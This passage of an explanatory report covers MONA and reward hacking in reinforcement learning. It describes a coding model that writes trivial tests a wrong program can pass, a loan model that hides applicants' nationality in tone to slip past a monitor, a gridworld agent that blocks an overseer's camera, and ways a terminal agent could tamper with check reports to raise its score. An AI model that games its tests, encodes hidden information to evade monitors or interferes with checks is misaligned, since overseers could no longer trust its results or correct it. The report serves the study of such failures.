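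| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary learner counts | MONA learner counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The model given ordinary training learned to write tests that a wrong program could pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

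The table also shows that the overseer rates both choices the same, so MONA doesn't push the model towards varied tests. The model probably kept writing reasonable tests because it did so before training. If varied tests were harder to get right, rating only correctness could push even a MONA learner towards easy ones.

### A loan decision and a blocked camera

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model read each rewritten application and penalised any mention of nationality.

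The model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it. Farquhar and colleagues present the result as a model learning to evade a monitor, but in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

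The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the camera then ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the trick takes 15, the intended route earns 0.94 points and the trick earns 1.85.

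Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps the learner looked ahead, and longer horizons made the trick more likely. When they added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the learner needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the trick. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA unlearned the habit about as fast as it had learned the task from scratch. So MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the learner from discovering the trick.

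### Does late feedback cause the hacking?

Both learners in these experiments received the same rewards at the same steps, and ordinary training still led to reward hacking. The learners differed only in how far ahead they counted rewards, so the experiments don't compare step rewards with final scores.

Delaying reward probably has little effect on what a learner ends up preferring, because the total return stays the same. If the developer withheld the 0.1 for the tests and gave the whole 1.1 at the end, repeating one easy test would still produce the highest return. The delay could change how quickly the learner finds this trick, or whether it finds it within a given amount of training. To measure that, an experimenter would have to train two full-horizon learners with identical total rewards, rewarding one step by step and the other only at the end. The MONA experiments don't include that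 comparison.

MONA needs a separate rating for every step, so a developer who has only a final score for the whole episode can't use it.

The developer also can't get those ratings by working backwards from the final score. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications by having an untrained copy of the model make the decision, then using the result to rate the rewritten application. The trained model learned to sway the copy by conveying nationality through tone, and the hacking returned. This rules out most of the methods described earlier for turning a final score into step rewards, because they are designed to favor the same behavior as the final score, while MONA requires ratings that are independent of what that score favors.

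The clarifying question from the last section shows a drawback of that independence, because under MONA the overseer has to predict that the question will prove useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and others (2025), who show evaluators simulated consequences so that the evaluators don't reward flattery. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future, more capable systems, it will be safer to keep basing ratings on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

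### When the overseer can't foresee a good plan

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA never does worse than the overseer would alone if the overseer's rating is exactly the return the overseer would get by finishing the task. MONA can still fall short of the best plan. In the earlier example, a learner goes left, where a good choice earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, or right, where a good choice earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. Suppose the overseer would go left and would make the bad choice on either side.

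The overseer's forecast is therefore 0 for going left and 1/2 for going right, so a MONA learner goes right. There it sees the immediate rewards and makes the good choice, for a total of 2/3. That is more than the overseer's own 0 but less than the 1 available on the left, because the overseer didn't foresee anyone making the good choice there. An overseer who predicted what a more skilful agent would do next could approve of going left. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a forecast to be the right compromise in many cases, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have carried out.

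Their example of a plan that nobody would have approved is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. In Go, the final result shows exactly who won, so there is no reason to give up such moves. In a task with a flawed score, an incomprehensible plan that scores well could be brilliant or exploiting the flaw, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

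MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. For example, the programming model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent can also earn approval by making an action look better than it is, so including a persuasive explanation with each action may make ratings less reliable. The film-trailer experiment shows that step judges can encourage bad work even when they aren't deceived. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more ratings.

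Farquhar and colleagues cite an objection by Richard Ngo (2020) that a model may learn to pursue long-term goals even if it is trained to optimize only one step ahead. They accept that MONA, which removes the reward for multi-step hacking, doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it. They advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly detect and fix.

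### An independent test with learned ratings

In the camera experiment, the overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is more reliable than anything a real overseer has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the forecasts with ratings learned from examples. One classifier predicted the chance of the intended behaviour, the other predicted the chance of the camera trick, and the reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

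| Training | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned ratings | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result but don't replicate the neural-network training. The third row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the trick, and this run can't show which.

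To train the second classifier, someone has to label examples of the hack, so they must know about it in advance. This is a problem for the design because MONA's main attraction was that the overseer didn't need to recognise the hack.

### A terminal agent with one score per run

Developers still train agents on final scores, partly because programs can compute them automatically. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter language model to work in a terminal, where it types commands and reads the output. A single task can take more than 300 turns.

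When they first scored each run as a pass or a fail, the model rose from 43.8% to 47.2% on a benchmark of 89 tasks, but never reached the 49.4% of a version trained on examples of successful work. Passes are rare in long tasks. If an agent gets each of 300 steps right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds in about 5% of runs. The survey by Chen and colleagues of 1,547 papers on long tasks also describes how a single pass or fail generally becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

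Yang and colleagues then set the reward to the number of automatic checks that the finished work passed, divided by 20. They call this a "dense process reward", but the model receives only one number at the end of a run, so it is whole-episode feedback. They also train a second network to predict the final score from the run so far, and use its predictions to assign credit to individual actions.

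| Checks in the task | Checks passed | Score | Task complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | No |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | No |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |

Harder tasks have more checks, so counting the checks passed gives more credit for progress on them than using the percentage passed would. But passing the last check earns no more credit than passing any other, even though the benchmark gives credit only for completed tasks.

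Training with this score raised the result from 49.4% to 64.0% at the best of several checkpoints, though results between 55% and 57% were typical for much of the run. This run also differed from the pass-or-fail run in its tasks, its starting model and a technique for stabilising training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from the new score.

In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, counting checks encouraged the agent to keep going to pass more of them, and runs grew without limit. In the main run, the average length doubled from about 10 to 21 turns and then levelled off. But on the benchmark, the trained agent used 94 turns per task, compared with 32 for the version it started from. On six tasks it failed to solve, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

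Longer runs aren't necessarily a sign of reward hacking. The extra turns may be useful work, and in another experiment runs grew from 22 to 30 turns because a fault in the agent's memory made it repeat finished steps. Step scores can also make runs too long, as they did with the film-trailer agent.

T1's agent took roughly a million turns during training, which had 110 updates of 512 runs each. People would have needed more than 8,000 hours to rate every turn at half a minute each. Yang and colleagues instead checked the tasks for flaws before training began. A language model rejected tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, checks too weak to verify the goal, or requirements missing from the instructions. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. The researchers then repaired the instructions of many tasks and audited them again.

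The audit can remove only the loopholes the auditor recognises, and it can't stop the agent from interfering with the checks during a run. The checks run in the same isolated computer that the agent controls, with nothing to detect tampering. Interference could even raise the score, because a run that passes overall scores 1 if the report on individual checks is missing or unreadable. For a task with four checks, damaging the report while still passing would raise the score from 0.2 to 1. Yang and colleagues record why each report failed, which should help them spot such a pattern, and they propose making the test files read-only.
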